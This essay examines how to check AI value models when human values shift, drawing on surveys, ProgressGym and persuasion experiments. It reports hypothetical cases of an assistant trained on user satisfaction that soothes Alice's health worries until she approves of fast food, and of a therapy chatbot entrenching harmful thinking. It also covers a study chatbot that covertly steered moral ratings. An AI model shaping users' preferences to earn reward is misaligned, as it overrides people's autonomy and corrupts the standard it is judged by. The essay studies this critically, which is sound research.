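# Checking what an AI has learned about human values when those values change and the AI can change them

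## Why does it matter when human values are measured?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to what people want or think is right. Nobody can write all of that down in advance, so developers usually let a system infer it from examples, such as choices people made, ratings they gave, and short verdicts on whether an act was acceptable. A *learned value model* is what the system has inferred. It may be a separate program that scores possible answers, or it may exist only in how a chatbot behaves. Developers check it by comparing it with a set of human judgements, called the *reference*.

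The reference always comes from a moment or set of moments, called its *time slice*. People's judgements shift, sometimes within a day and sometimes over generations, and an AI system that talks with people regularly can be one of the causes. An unchanged learned value model can therefore match people's judgements at one time and not at another.

### How developers build and check a value model

The most familiar explicit kind is the reward model. Developers collect prompts, each with two or more possible responses, and have people rank the responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, notes that automated judges can also supply rankings. Developers then train the reward model until it tends to give the higher-ranked response the higher score.

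The reward model approximates a *reward function*, a rule that scores each action and its result by how good someone considers them. The score depends on what that person values at the time. Someone on a diet would score ordering a hamburger differently a year after giving the diet up. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and *optimisation* is the search for the policy that collects the most reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, developers first fit a reward model to people's preferences and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Mistakes in the reward model therefore carry over into the chatbot's behaviour.

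Some systems learn moral judgement more directly. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, which learned from 1.7 million judgements on everyday situations. The researchers took these from datasets published in 2020 and 2021 and kept the crowdworkers' verdicts unchanged. Delphi therefore learned roughly what those workers found acceptable in those years.

To check a reward model, developers hold some comparisons back from training and count how often the model ranks them as people did. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the formal definition. Each comparison consists of a prompt, a response the person chose and a response the person rejected. The model earns one point for scoring the chosen response higher, half a point for scoring the two equally, and nothing otherwise:

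accuracy = (comparisons ranked correctly + ½ × comparisons scored equal) ÷ all comparisons

*LegalRewardBench* (2026) mainly measures pairwise accuracy on legal answers, which is how often a model picks the preferred answer of two. Random guessing would score about 50%. In *DualEval* (2026), which tested reward models against real human preferences, a public model picked the human favourite in 57% of coding comparisons and 71% of mathematical ones, while a proprietary model did so in 74% and 88%. The samples were small (120 to 376 comparisons in each domain), and the researchers kept only comparisons with a clear human winner. That filter makes the score easier to interpret, but it removes the cases in which people had no clear preference, and those may be a large part of the difficulty with human values.

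### The fixed target

Accuracy is defined without regard to when people made the judgements it is measured against. Once someone has chosen one response over another, that choice counts as correct from then on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this the static-preference assumption, under which developers model a person's preferences with a single reward function and train the AI to optimise it. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) finds the same assumption in work on privacy, where researchers have represented a value by preferences fixed beforehand. It also distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system correctly incorporates the values its builders meant to put in, from validation, which checks whether its decisions accord with human values. A model built faithfully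 from old judgements could pass verification and fail validation simply because people's values have changed.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

Suppose the assistant's learned value model contains just one prediction, that Alice wants it to refuse the order. The prediction is right if we check it with Alice when she gives the instruction, but wrong if we check it later, when she is hungry for a burger. More data would not help, since a hundred more interviews with the earlier Alice would only make us surer of what she thinks. There is also no easy rule for choosing which Alice to follow. Overriding the later Alice, who will eat the meal, seems to disrespect her autonomy.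 But the earlier Alice foresaw the later request and asked the assistant to discount it.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) divides the alignment problem into a normative problem (what should the target be?), an epistemic problem (what do people want, and what will actions lead to?) and a dynamic problem (the target changes). Accuracy on held-out comparisons addresses part of the epistemic problem. It doesn't help in Alice's case, because the developers may know exactly what she wanted on each occasion.

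### Noise, unaided change and influence

Two measurements of the same person's values can differ for distinct reasons. One is *noise*, variation in the answers without any change in the values behind them. Alice might misread the question or answer in a bad mood, and would say something else an hour later. Another is *unaided change*, change in her values that would have happened without the AI system. For example, a friend might die young, and Alice might decide that she would rather enjoy her dinners.

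Carroll and colleagues' second version of the story illustrates *influence*. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it has learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than urging her to eat well, so it soothes her. By the end, Alice is content with her fast food and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start. Influence in this sense means any difference between how people's values develop with the AI system and how they would have developed without it. It isn't necessarily bad, since a good tutor has influence too.

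Each of these causes calls for a different response. Developers can average noise away by asking more often. Unaided change is a reason to update the reference, at least if one thinks people are entitled to revise their own views. If the difference comes from the system's influence, updating the reference means checking the system against answers it helped to produce. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*, in which an AI system's actions alter the preferences by which people will later evaluate it. This is plausible, since randomised experiments have found that writing with an opinionated language model can shift people's views on policy.

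The two measurements are not enough to tell which case applies. Suppose that in January Alice wants her orders refused, and in June she wants them filled. Her answers would be the same whether a friend's death or a soothing assistant changed her mind. To attribute any of the difference to the assistant, somebody has to estimate what Alice would have wanted in June without it. Carroll and colleagues define that comparison by an *inaction policy*, a baseline in which the AI does nothing. The definition is clear, but nobody can check the estimate by asking Alice, because she did have the assistant from January to June.

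### Is there a settled value to find?

Armstrong, in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, doubts that people hold a definite view at each moment. The story has so far assumed that Alice does, and that the difficulty is choosing when to measure it. His main example is a survey about foreign journalists. When interviewers first asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When the order was reversed, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. Armstrong argues that "Which answers were the respondents' real values?" is the wrong question. Most of them presumably valued both a free press and their country, and whichever question came first drew their attention to one of the two.

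Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, trace these figures to an experiment that Hyman and Sheatsley ran in 1948 and published in 1950, the year Armstrong gives. They put the lower figure at 37% and note that the 73% came from a different group of respondents, so the experiment didn't observe any individual changing their answer. But if the two groups were alike, at least a third of Americans would have answered differently had the questions been asked in the other order.

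Later work found the effect again, though smaller. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, about half of respondents would admit communist reporters if that question came first, and nearly three quarters if it came second, according to *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988). The usual explanation is that people feel they should be evenhanded. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters finds it hard to deny Russian reporters the same treatment, while someone asked about communist reporters first is more likely to answer from feelings about communism. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues tested a similar pair of questions about political donations by unions and by businesses. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, question order changed support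 for donations by businesses by roughly four to six percentage points.

The respondents may still have had settled values. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and images in long-term memory, and a survey answer as drawing on whichever part of it comes to mind most easily. On their account, the attitude can be stable while the answers vary, so the swing would be noise. Nobody can settle the matter by looking up the true answer. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out that a factual question, such as one about hourly pay, has a true answer that can in principle be found from another source, but an opinion question has no such answer. Researchers can give different versions of a question to comparable groups and see whether the answers agree, but disagreement does not show which version is right. A value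 model trained on people's opinions has the same limitation, however many comparisons it ranks correctly.

Some evidence suggests that question order affects some people's answers more than others'. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith reanalysed Schuman and Presser's data and found that support for American reporters in Russia differed between the two question orders by only 3 points among people willing to admit communist reporters, but by 18 points among people unwilling to admit them. The comparison is rough because question order also affected who fell into each group. In two other experiments, on taxes and on confidence in business, Smith found large effects among people in the middle of the scale and suggested that many of them had no fixed attitude. Smith looked for signs of this, such as low interest or knowledge, but found little beyond a higher rate of non-voting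 in one of the two experiments.

This fits the moderate claim Armstrong defends better than it fits a sweeping one. He accepts that some people held press freedom or national security as a firm value, and he expects people to be most changeable on the issues they have thought about least. On those issues, part of the reference forms when someone asks the question.

The survey also shows why noise and change are hard to separate neatly. Tourangeau and Rasinski observe that a question's context sometimes changes people's attitudes lastingly, for example by leading them to apply a norm they hadn't realized was relevant. A respondent who thinks of fairness only because of the earlier question may have learned something, or the answer may be a quirk of measurement. If an AI system decides which question comes first, the same shift counts as influence, even though the system hasn't lied or made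 an argument.

If people's future values depend on accidental facts, a sufficiently capable agent can steer those values by arranging the facts. Armstrong summarises this as "contingent means manipulable". We can't simply remove the accidental influences, because without them the values are too indefinite to guide anyone. Somebody has to choose how to fill them in, and that choice is itself a value judgement. When considering whether people's drunken actions reveal their true values, Armstrong asks whether those people want them to, and notes that they will probably decide this while sober. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that when people's preferences are shaped partly by their dealings with an AI system, satisfying those preferences doesn't show whether the system respects their agency or gets its way by shaping what they want.

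### Value lock-in

One option is to pick a moment and hold the AI to the values people have then. This keeps the standard fixed but risks *value lock-in*, in which one period's values become so entrenched that revising them later is slow or impossible.

An out-of-date model leads to lock-in only if it also influences people. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that developers train on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would have come to question them later. Retraining on new answers from Charlie may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for the same encouragement.

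Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, mathematically model a population of such pairs. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it. When circumstances change and call for different values, a strong pull slows the user's adjustment. The researchers assume this pull exists because they suppose that people will trust a closely aligned assistant more. The model therefore shows what follows if assistants work this way, but does not test whether they do. The researchers' case against freezing values also draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people in ways they could not have grasped beforehand. Holding people to their present values may keep them from such experiences.

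Still, people want an assistant to resist change somewhat, as Alice's first instruction shows. This resistance becomes lock-in when she can no longer withdraw the instruction, or when the assistant has made sure she never wants to.

### The candidate moments

If neither the latest answer nor the earliest is automatically right, whoever designs a check has to specify which one it uses. Carroll and colleagues compare versions of the following options in a formal model of choice under changing reward functions.

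| Time slice | Whose judgement serves as the reference | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | The person before the system could affect her | Alice when she first sets up the assistant |
| Now | The person at the moment of each action | Alice as she orders the burger |
| Afterwards | The person looking back | Alice months later, content with fast food |
| Without the AI | The person she would have become if the system had done nothing | Alice after the same months with no assistant |
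| Idealised | The person under conditions that somebody has singled out as better for judging | Alice with full information about diet and free of known biases |

A reference can also combine a person's values from several moments. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a person whose values change should choose using a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. The question is then how much weight each of Alice's selves deserves.

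## How do people's moral judgements change without AI?

People's moral judgements change over days, years and centuries. The changes tend to be larger over longer periods, but the evidence is worse. Researchers can study changes over days by asking the same person the same question repeatedly. For changes over years, they mostly rely on surveys, which often sample different people each time. For changes over centuries, they have only written records.

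### Days: who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Before choosing, participants saw eight facts about each patient: number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, hours a week the patient could work afterwards, past drinking, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney.

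Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients sometimes swapped between left and right, so people would be less likely to recognise them. Participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

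For each repeated comparison, the researchers counted how often each participant departed from their usual choice of patient. Participants did so 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when equal numbers of facts favoured each.

Inconsistency of this kind limits how well any learned value model can score. If Alice departs from her usual choice one time in five, a model that always predicts her usual choice will be right only 80% of the time, even if the departures are noise and the model has her values exactly right.

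Keswani and colleagues doubt that it is all noise. People were less consistent on comparisons they found harder, and those who relied on more of the facts were less consistent overall. Longer deliberation also went with more changes of answer. The researchers conclude that the instability reflects how people were thinking and isn't merely random. But noise would produce the first of these patterns too. To measure difficulty, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices into scores:

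ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum over all facts of [weight of the fact × (A's value − B's value)]

When the two patients score nearly the same, the right-hand side is close to zero and the choice is close to a coin toss. Someone whose weights never change will therefore change their answer most often on the hard comparisons.

In a second, more informative test, they fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often two sessions' models agreed about 10,000 randomly generated pairs of patients, correcting for agreement by chance. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of the same person will disagree somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. That error should be about the same whether the sessions were two days apart or eight, yet agreement fell as the gap grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but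 it suggests that some people were deciding differently by the end.

It is harder to say whether they were deciding better. People who answered the repeated comparisons consistently tended to rely more, over the sessions, on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been tired and stopped reading the rest, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers. Or making a few hundred choices may have taught them what they cared about, in which case a developer should prefer their late ones. The least consistent people kept using many facts throughout. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may have been weighing each case afresh because a life was at stake. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show which of these explanations are right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. That would help only as far as people know their reasons.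 When the researchers asked those who had completed all five sessions, even people with steady answers tended to name more facts as important than their choices reflected.

The instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, how consistent their answers were and how well their sessions agreed. Models trained on one person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, though it predicted every group worse than the individual models did. In the unstable group, models trained on a single session also tended to become less accurate as more comparisons went by, and this trend was statistically clear for three of the four training sessions. A learned value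 model may therefore begin to go out of date within days for some people, though their later answers may just have been noisier.

The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and doctors who allocate real kidneys may be steadier. The study was also too short to show what most people mean by a change in values.

### Years: changed minds and new generations

A society's moral judgements can change because individuals change their minds or through what sociologists call *cohort replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. The difference matters for checking a learned value model because, if all the change comes from replacement, a model of what one person thinks can stay accurate for decades while a model of what the public thinks goes out of date.

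Two interviews with the same person can't separate a change of mind from noise, but a third interview helps. Between 2006 and 2014 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, interviewed several groups of people three times each, at two-year intervals. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used these interviews to compare two accounts of where an answer comes from:

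active updating: answer now = previous answer + effect of whatever has happened since

settled dispositions: answer now = the person's lasting tendency + a passing influence

Suppose someone answers yes in the first interview and no in the second. If people update, the third answer will probably be no, because the second answer reflects the person's new view. If people have settled dispositions, the first two answers are equally good guides to the third.

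One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes were noise, about half of these people, or 129, should have given their second answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. A more generous count assumes that everyone who really changed kept the new answer and that half of the others kept it by chance. By that count, about 37 people really changed, which is still under 2% of the sample.

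The pattern was similar across most of the 183 questions and scales they examined. About 40% showed no evidence of lasting change, and on most of the others it was rare. Where age made a difference, it was usually younger people whose answers changed. For example, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves.

The method would not detect a shift that moved everyone by the same amount in the same direction, and four years is a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence, from surveys that follow people for longer, that attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, concludes that change within individuals is common but generally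 small. These findings are compatible with Kiley and Vaisey's if many people change a little and few change a lot.

The main exception in Kiley and Vaisey's data was gay rights, where all six questions showed evidence of lasting individual change. Opinion on legalising marijuana had also shifted a good deal in recent years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to cohort replacement. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an even clearer case of replacement. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted communist books banned from public libraries. Only a quarter did 47 years later, yet views within each generation had hardly changed.

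The change in attitudes to same-sex relationships is therefore unusual, but it is also among the best-documented large moral shifts. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) uses almost 40,000 responses to the General Social Survey. The share of Americans who considered sexual relations between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018, with nearly all of the rise coming after 1990.

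To divide the change between its two sources, they estimated how acceptance varied with a person's year of birth and with the year of the survey. The change within generations is the survey-year effect multiplied by the length of the period. The change due to replacement is the birth-year effect multiplied by the difference in average birth year between the first and last surveys. The table gives their results in percentage points. They estimated each row separately, so the figures for the periods don't add up exactly to the total.

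| Period | Change within generations | Change from cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The first row shows that a stable average can hide change. Public opinion hardly moved between 1973 and 1991 because two changes cancelled out. Existing generations were becoming less accepting, while more accepting generations replaced the oldest. A developer who compared only the averages would have missed both changes.

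The division between the two columns is approximate. The General Social Survey interviewed mostly different people each time, and the method can't separate the effects of age, generation and historical period. Still, other evidence supports a large role for people changing their minds. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) followed a panel of Americans from 2008 to 2016 and judge that attitudes changed too fast for cohort replacement to be the only cause. According to The Economist's *Talkin’ ’bout my generation*, support for gay marriage rose by about 30 points within each generation after 2004, even among people born between 1928 and 1945, whose support rose from 20% to 49%.

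It is less clear why so many people changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey suspect that the issue's prominence made people unusually open to revising their views. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention other possible causes, but say their method cannot isolate any of them. More people came to know someone who was openly gay, public debate moved from religion towards civil rights, and some states legalised same-sex marriage. The cause matters because one might trust a change of mind that came from getting to know a gay colleague more than one that came from following party leaders.

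The trend has not continued. In Gallup polls, support for same-sex marriage was about 42% two decades ago (Lotz, *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*, 2026). It peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023 and had fallen to 65% by May 2026 (*U.S. support for LGBTQ+ issues remains below recent highs, Gallup finds*, 2026). The share who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable was 62%, the lowest since 2016. Most of the decline came from Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) also finds a dip since 2022, though a majority still supports same-sex marriage. Downey's *Sexual morality* finds that opposition to same-sex relations has increased a little since 2020.

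The datasets behind Delphi, the moral-judgement system described earlier, date from 2020 and 2021, close to the peak. If Delphi learned its crowdworkers' views on this subject correctly, it may now be more accepting than the public is. A developer who extended the trend to predict later views would have done worse, because a straight line from 42% two decades ago through the 2022 peak would put support in 2026 at almost 80%.

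The recent decline is also harder to classify as change without AI than the earlier rise. Chatbots can't explain why Americans changed their minds in the 1990s, but the fall since 2022 coincides with their spread. Gallup links the fall to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes, but a poll can't show what opinion would have been without chatbots. Older surveys are therefore a better guide to how opinion changes without AI, even though they describe a different public.

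### Centuries: ProgressGym

There are no surveys of people's moral views from the Middle Ages. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to make up for this with language models trained on old texts. They want AI systems to learn how moral views develop over time, rather than simply reinforce present views.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. They removed scanning errors and editors' notes, and used a small language model to tidy the text and translate older English into modern English. They then trained copies of Llama 3, an openly available language model, in two sizes on the texts of each century from the 13th to the 21st. The resulting 18 models, two per century, were meant to represent the people of the time.

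The researchers measured each stand-in's values with a questionnaire of 5,104 questions. They grouped the answers into 19 dimensions, which cover moral rules such as not deceiving people, concerns such as loyalty and fairness, and broad views of the world. This gave each stand-in a list of 19 numbers. They compared lists using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the numbers in two lists are in the same proportions and gets smaller as the proportions diverge.

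An AI system then goes through the centuries in order. It can learn about the values only by questioning the current stand-in. It has one of three tasks.

- In *following*, it should match the values of the current century. The score adds up its similarity to each century's stand-in, and the maximum is 8.
- In *predicting*, it should also resemble the centuries still to come. The maximum is 45.
- In *co-evolving*, the stand-in also learns from the AI's answers. The score depends on how closely the stand-in's values then resemble those of the real historical sequence, again with a maximum of 45.

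In the first two tasks history takes its course whatever the AI does, so all the change is unaided. The third adds influence.

The researchers tried three strategies. The simplest retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. The other two forecast future preferences and train the AI on the forecast. A linear forecast continues the change between the last two centuries for one more century. If the 16th-century stand-in preferred the second of two answers (−1) and the 17th-century one preferred the first (+1), the forecast for the 18th century is 1 + 2 = 3, a strong preference for the first answer. A second-order forecast fits a curve to the last three centuries and extends it by two centuries.

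The scores below are for systems trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model to people's choices without building a separate reward model. In each century, training started from the system's version from the previous century.

| Strategy | Following (max. 8) | Predicting (max. 45) | Co-evolving (max. 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current values | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
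| Linear forecast | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order forecast | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

The linear forecast never came first on any task, with either direct preference optimisation or RLHF. Qiu and colleagues take this as a hint that moral progress is more complicated than a straight line, though they call their results exploratory. The hint is weak, because with direct preference optimisation the linear forecast was barely behind simple retraining, and neither kind of forecasting helped in the prediction task. With RLHF the linear forecast failed badly when each century's system built on the last, scoring 0.58 on following and 5.09 on predicting. But the researchers say such collapses usually occur because repeated training has damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. When they started again from the original model each century, the same forecast scored 6.24 and 27.16. The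 recent fall in support for same-sex marriage is better evidence that moral views don't change in a straight line.

Even the good scores are difficult to interpret, because the stand-ins resemble one another. On some groups of questions, such as those about loyalty and fairness, similarity stayed high across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. Alternatively, the stand-ins may all still be largely Llama 3, which was trained on an enormous amount of modern text before any medieval text. When the researchers asked the 13th-century model about God and the king, its answer was that in many monarchies the king "is often considered to be appointed by God". A medieval subject is unlikely to have put it so neutrally. The researchers say that the stand-ins have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

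The texts are overwhelmingly in English, and the mix of sources changes from century to century, so a difference between two stand-ins may reflect a difference between, say, religious books and court records rather than a change in moral judgements. Old books also mainly record the views of people who could write and find a publisher. A fixed questionnaire can measure changes in support for an idea but can't detect the arrival of a new one, which Qiu and colleagues think has been a major force in moral progress.

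ProgressGym's method of scoring prediction raises a different kind of problem. For each century, the calculation finds the AI's best match among that century and all later ones, then adds up the results. Resembling the 21st century can therefore earn credit nine times, while resembling the 13th earns it only once. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because they don't assume that morality improves in a particular direction. That is right in one sense, since they don't say which values are better, but they reward the AI for being closer to whatever came later and call the result a measure of progress.

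### Is later better?

The case for treating moral change as progress starts from past mistakes. Many societies accepted slavery, and many people in them saw nothing wrong with it. Kiley and Vaisey note that as recently as 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

If earlier generations were badly wrong about things they felt sure of, ours is probably wrong about some things too. Qiu and colleagues infer that an AI system trained on present-day preferences will pick up moral errors nobody has noticed yet, and may help to entrench them. A value model fitted to American opinion in 1972 would have included substantial support for banning interracial marriage. It could have scored well on held-out answers from the same year, because the people who gave those answers would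 have had the same prejudices.

Values don't improve just because time passes. We call abolition progress because we think slavery was wrong, not because abolition came later. If people judge the past by their own values, almost any history will look to them like progress towards the truth. If opinion had moved the other way, people would presumably have called that progress too.

Support for same-sex marriage rose until 2022 and has fallen since. Someone who assumes that later moral views are better must count both changes as progress. Most people will think that one of them was a mistake, and they will base that judgement on a view about same-sex marriage or about how people came to change their minds, rather than on which change came later. Someone who thinks a few years are too short to judge by, and trusts the trend over centuries instead, may be right about slavery but still needs a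 reason to trust that trend other than its length.

I think the objection defeats ProgressGym's scoring rule but leaves the argument against freezing today's values mostly intact.

That argument needs only the premise that some of our present values are probably mistaken and the hope that people will sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. It doesn't require each generation to be wiser than the last. A society that expects to make moral errors in both directions has good reason to keep its AI systems open to revision.

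A developer has equally good reason not to accept every revision to people's moral judgements. People in 2050 can be wrong just as people in 2026 can, so a developer who always updates to the newest answers will copy new errors along with the corrections.

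## How far can AI systems move people's moral views?

Researchers can estimate what people like Alice would have wanted without an AI assistant, though nobody can find this out for Alice herself. They randomly assign some people to talk with an AI system and others to do something else. The two groups should then be alike on average, so a difference between their later answers is an estimate of the AI's influence.

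These experiments measure different things. A *verdict* is a judgement about one act, such as how wrong it was for a manager to promote a relative. A *value priority* is the weight someone gives one value relative to others, such as family loyalty relative to fairness, and it affects how they judge many cases. An *opinion* is a position on a public question, such as whether to raise a tax, and usually depends on beliefs about facts as well as on values. Any of these can change without the others. For example, someone who learns that nobody else applied for the job might judge the manager less harshly but care about fairness as much as before.

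### Verdicts on particular acts

The simplest experiment is to give people advice about a moral problem and see whether they follow it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), researchers did this with a dilemma, varying whether the advice included an argument and whether they told participants it came from ChatGPT. The advice influenced participants' judgments even without an argument. The researchers suggest that people find dilemmas a burden and will take any advice that relieves them of it.

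Reasons mattered more in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026). AI recommendations that gave reasons influenced moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people did, while unexplained recommendations had less effect. Neither result shows that anyone's values changed, because a person torn between two options may let a recommendation decide without caring any more about what it favours.

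*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim. The 53 participants, mostly students in their early twenties in Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hit a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and in another, a judge took a criminal case although the defendant was a friend. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

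The chatbot pushed against the first rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the person was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up more serious considerations, such as foreseeable harm. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. It had instructions to stay respectful and neutral in tone and never to reveal which way it was pushing. The table shows the average ratings of the 26 people it pushed in both directions.

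| Ratings | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ratings, pushed up | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| High ratings, pushed down | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control (unrelated chat) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, the high ratings fell a little further, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

However, ratings tend to move this way even when nothing has influenced them. Someone whose usual view is a 4 might answer 3 one day and 5 the next. If researchers pick out low answers, many will be ones that happened to fall below the person's usual view, so the next answers will be higher on average. Answers that follow high ones will be lower on average for the same reason. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, would produce the same pattern of rises and falls as in the table.

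The steady control ratings don't rule out drift toward the middle of the scale, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out. The same problem affects the "persuasion index" that Teng and colleagues use to measure the overall effect. Suppose someone rates two acts 3 and 7 and later, without any influence, rates them 4 and 6. In the persuasion condition, the index counts both changes as successes and averages them as proportions of the first rating, giving (1/3 + 1/7) ÷ 2, or about 0.24. In the control condition, it counts the second change as negative, giving (1/3 − 1/7) ÷ 2, or about 0.10. The chatbot would therefore appear to have changed the ratings even if it had no effect.

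In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues check for regression to the mean by comparing high ratings only with high control ratings, and low with low. Just after the conversation, both the high ratings (p = 0.045) and the low ratings (p = 0.008) that the chatbot had worked on had moved more than the matching control ratings. Regression alone therefore probably doesn't explain the immediate shift, though the comparison of low ratings involves only about two dozen people.

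It is less clear that the chatbot's steering caused the change in ratings. People in the control condition had talked about pets for five minutes and could repeat their earlier rating. The others had spent that time thinking about the act they were rating, and a neutral discussion of it might also have moved extreme ratings towards the middle.

The evidence that the shift lasted is much weaker. The supplement compares the ratings from just after the conversation with those from two weeks later. Over that period the high control ratings fell (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as persistence, but the fall in the control ratings also closed at least some of the gap that the chatbot had opened. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would have to compare the whole change, from the first rating to the last,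 with the change in matching control ratings, and they don't report that comparison. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every act, because regression to the mean would then have affected both directions equally.

Even a lasting shift would have changed only people's verdicts on acts they felt unsure about. The researchers chose acts that an earlier group had rated as moderately immoral, and the group's average confidence in its rating of each act ranged from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. The conversations also had little consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved. If participants had come to care less about nepotism, for example, they would probably have wanted to punish it less.

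### Value priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured priorities directly, and their assistants were not trying to persuade anyone. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, each of which set personal interests against obligations to others. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Another had signed a lease two hours away from a family that depended on him for rent and the care of a disabled sibling.

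All 200 participants gave advice on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each. They received AI input only on the second. Before writing their advice on it, 150 talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the assistants to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

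The questionnaire describes people with various values, and participants say how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each participant's average answer, so that the scores show what a person values relative to other things, and then calculated:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

Self-enhancement covers achievement and getting ahead, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Conservation covers tradition, conformity and security. The weights 4 and 3 reflect the number of questions about each value. The effect of the conversation is then a difference between two changes:

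effect = change in personal focus among those who chatted − change among those who read

All the groups began on the social side of the scale. After the conversation, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than with the fixed text, by 0.38 more with Claude and by 0.31 more with Gemini. These are effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, or roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement. Participants rated concern for others about as highly as before, but lower relative to everything else they rated.

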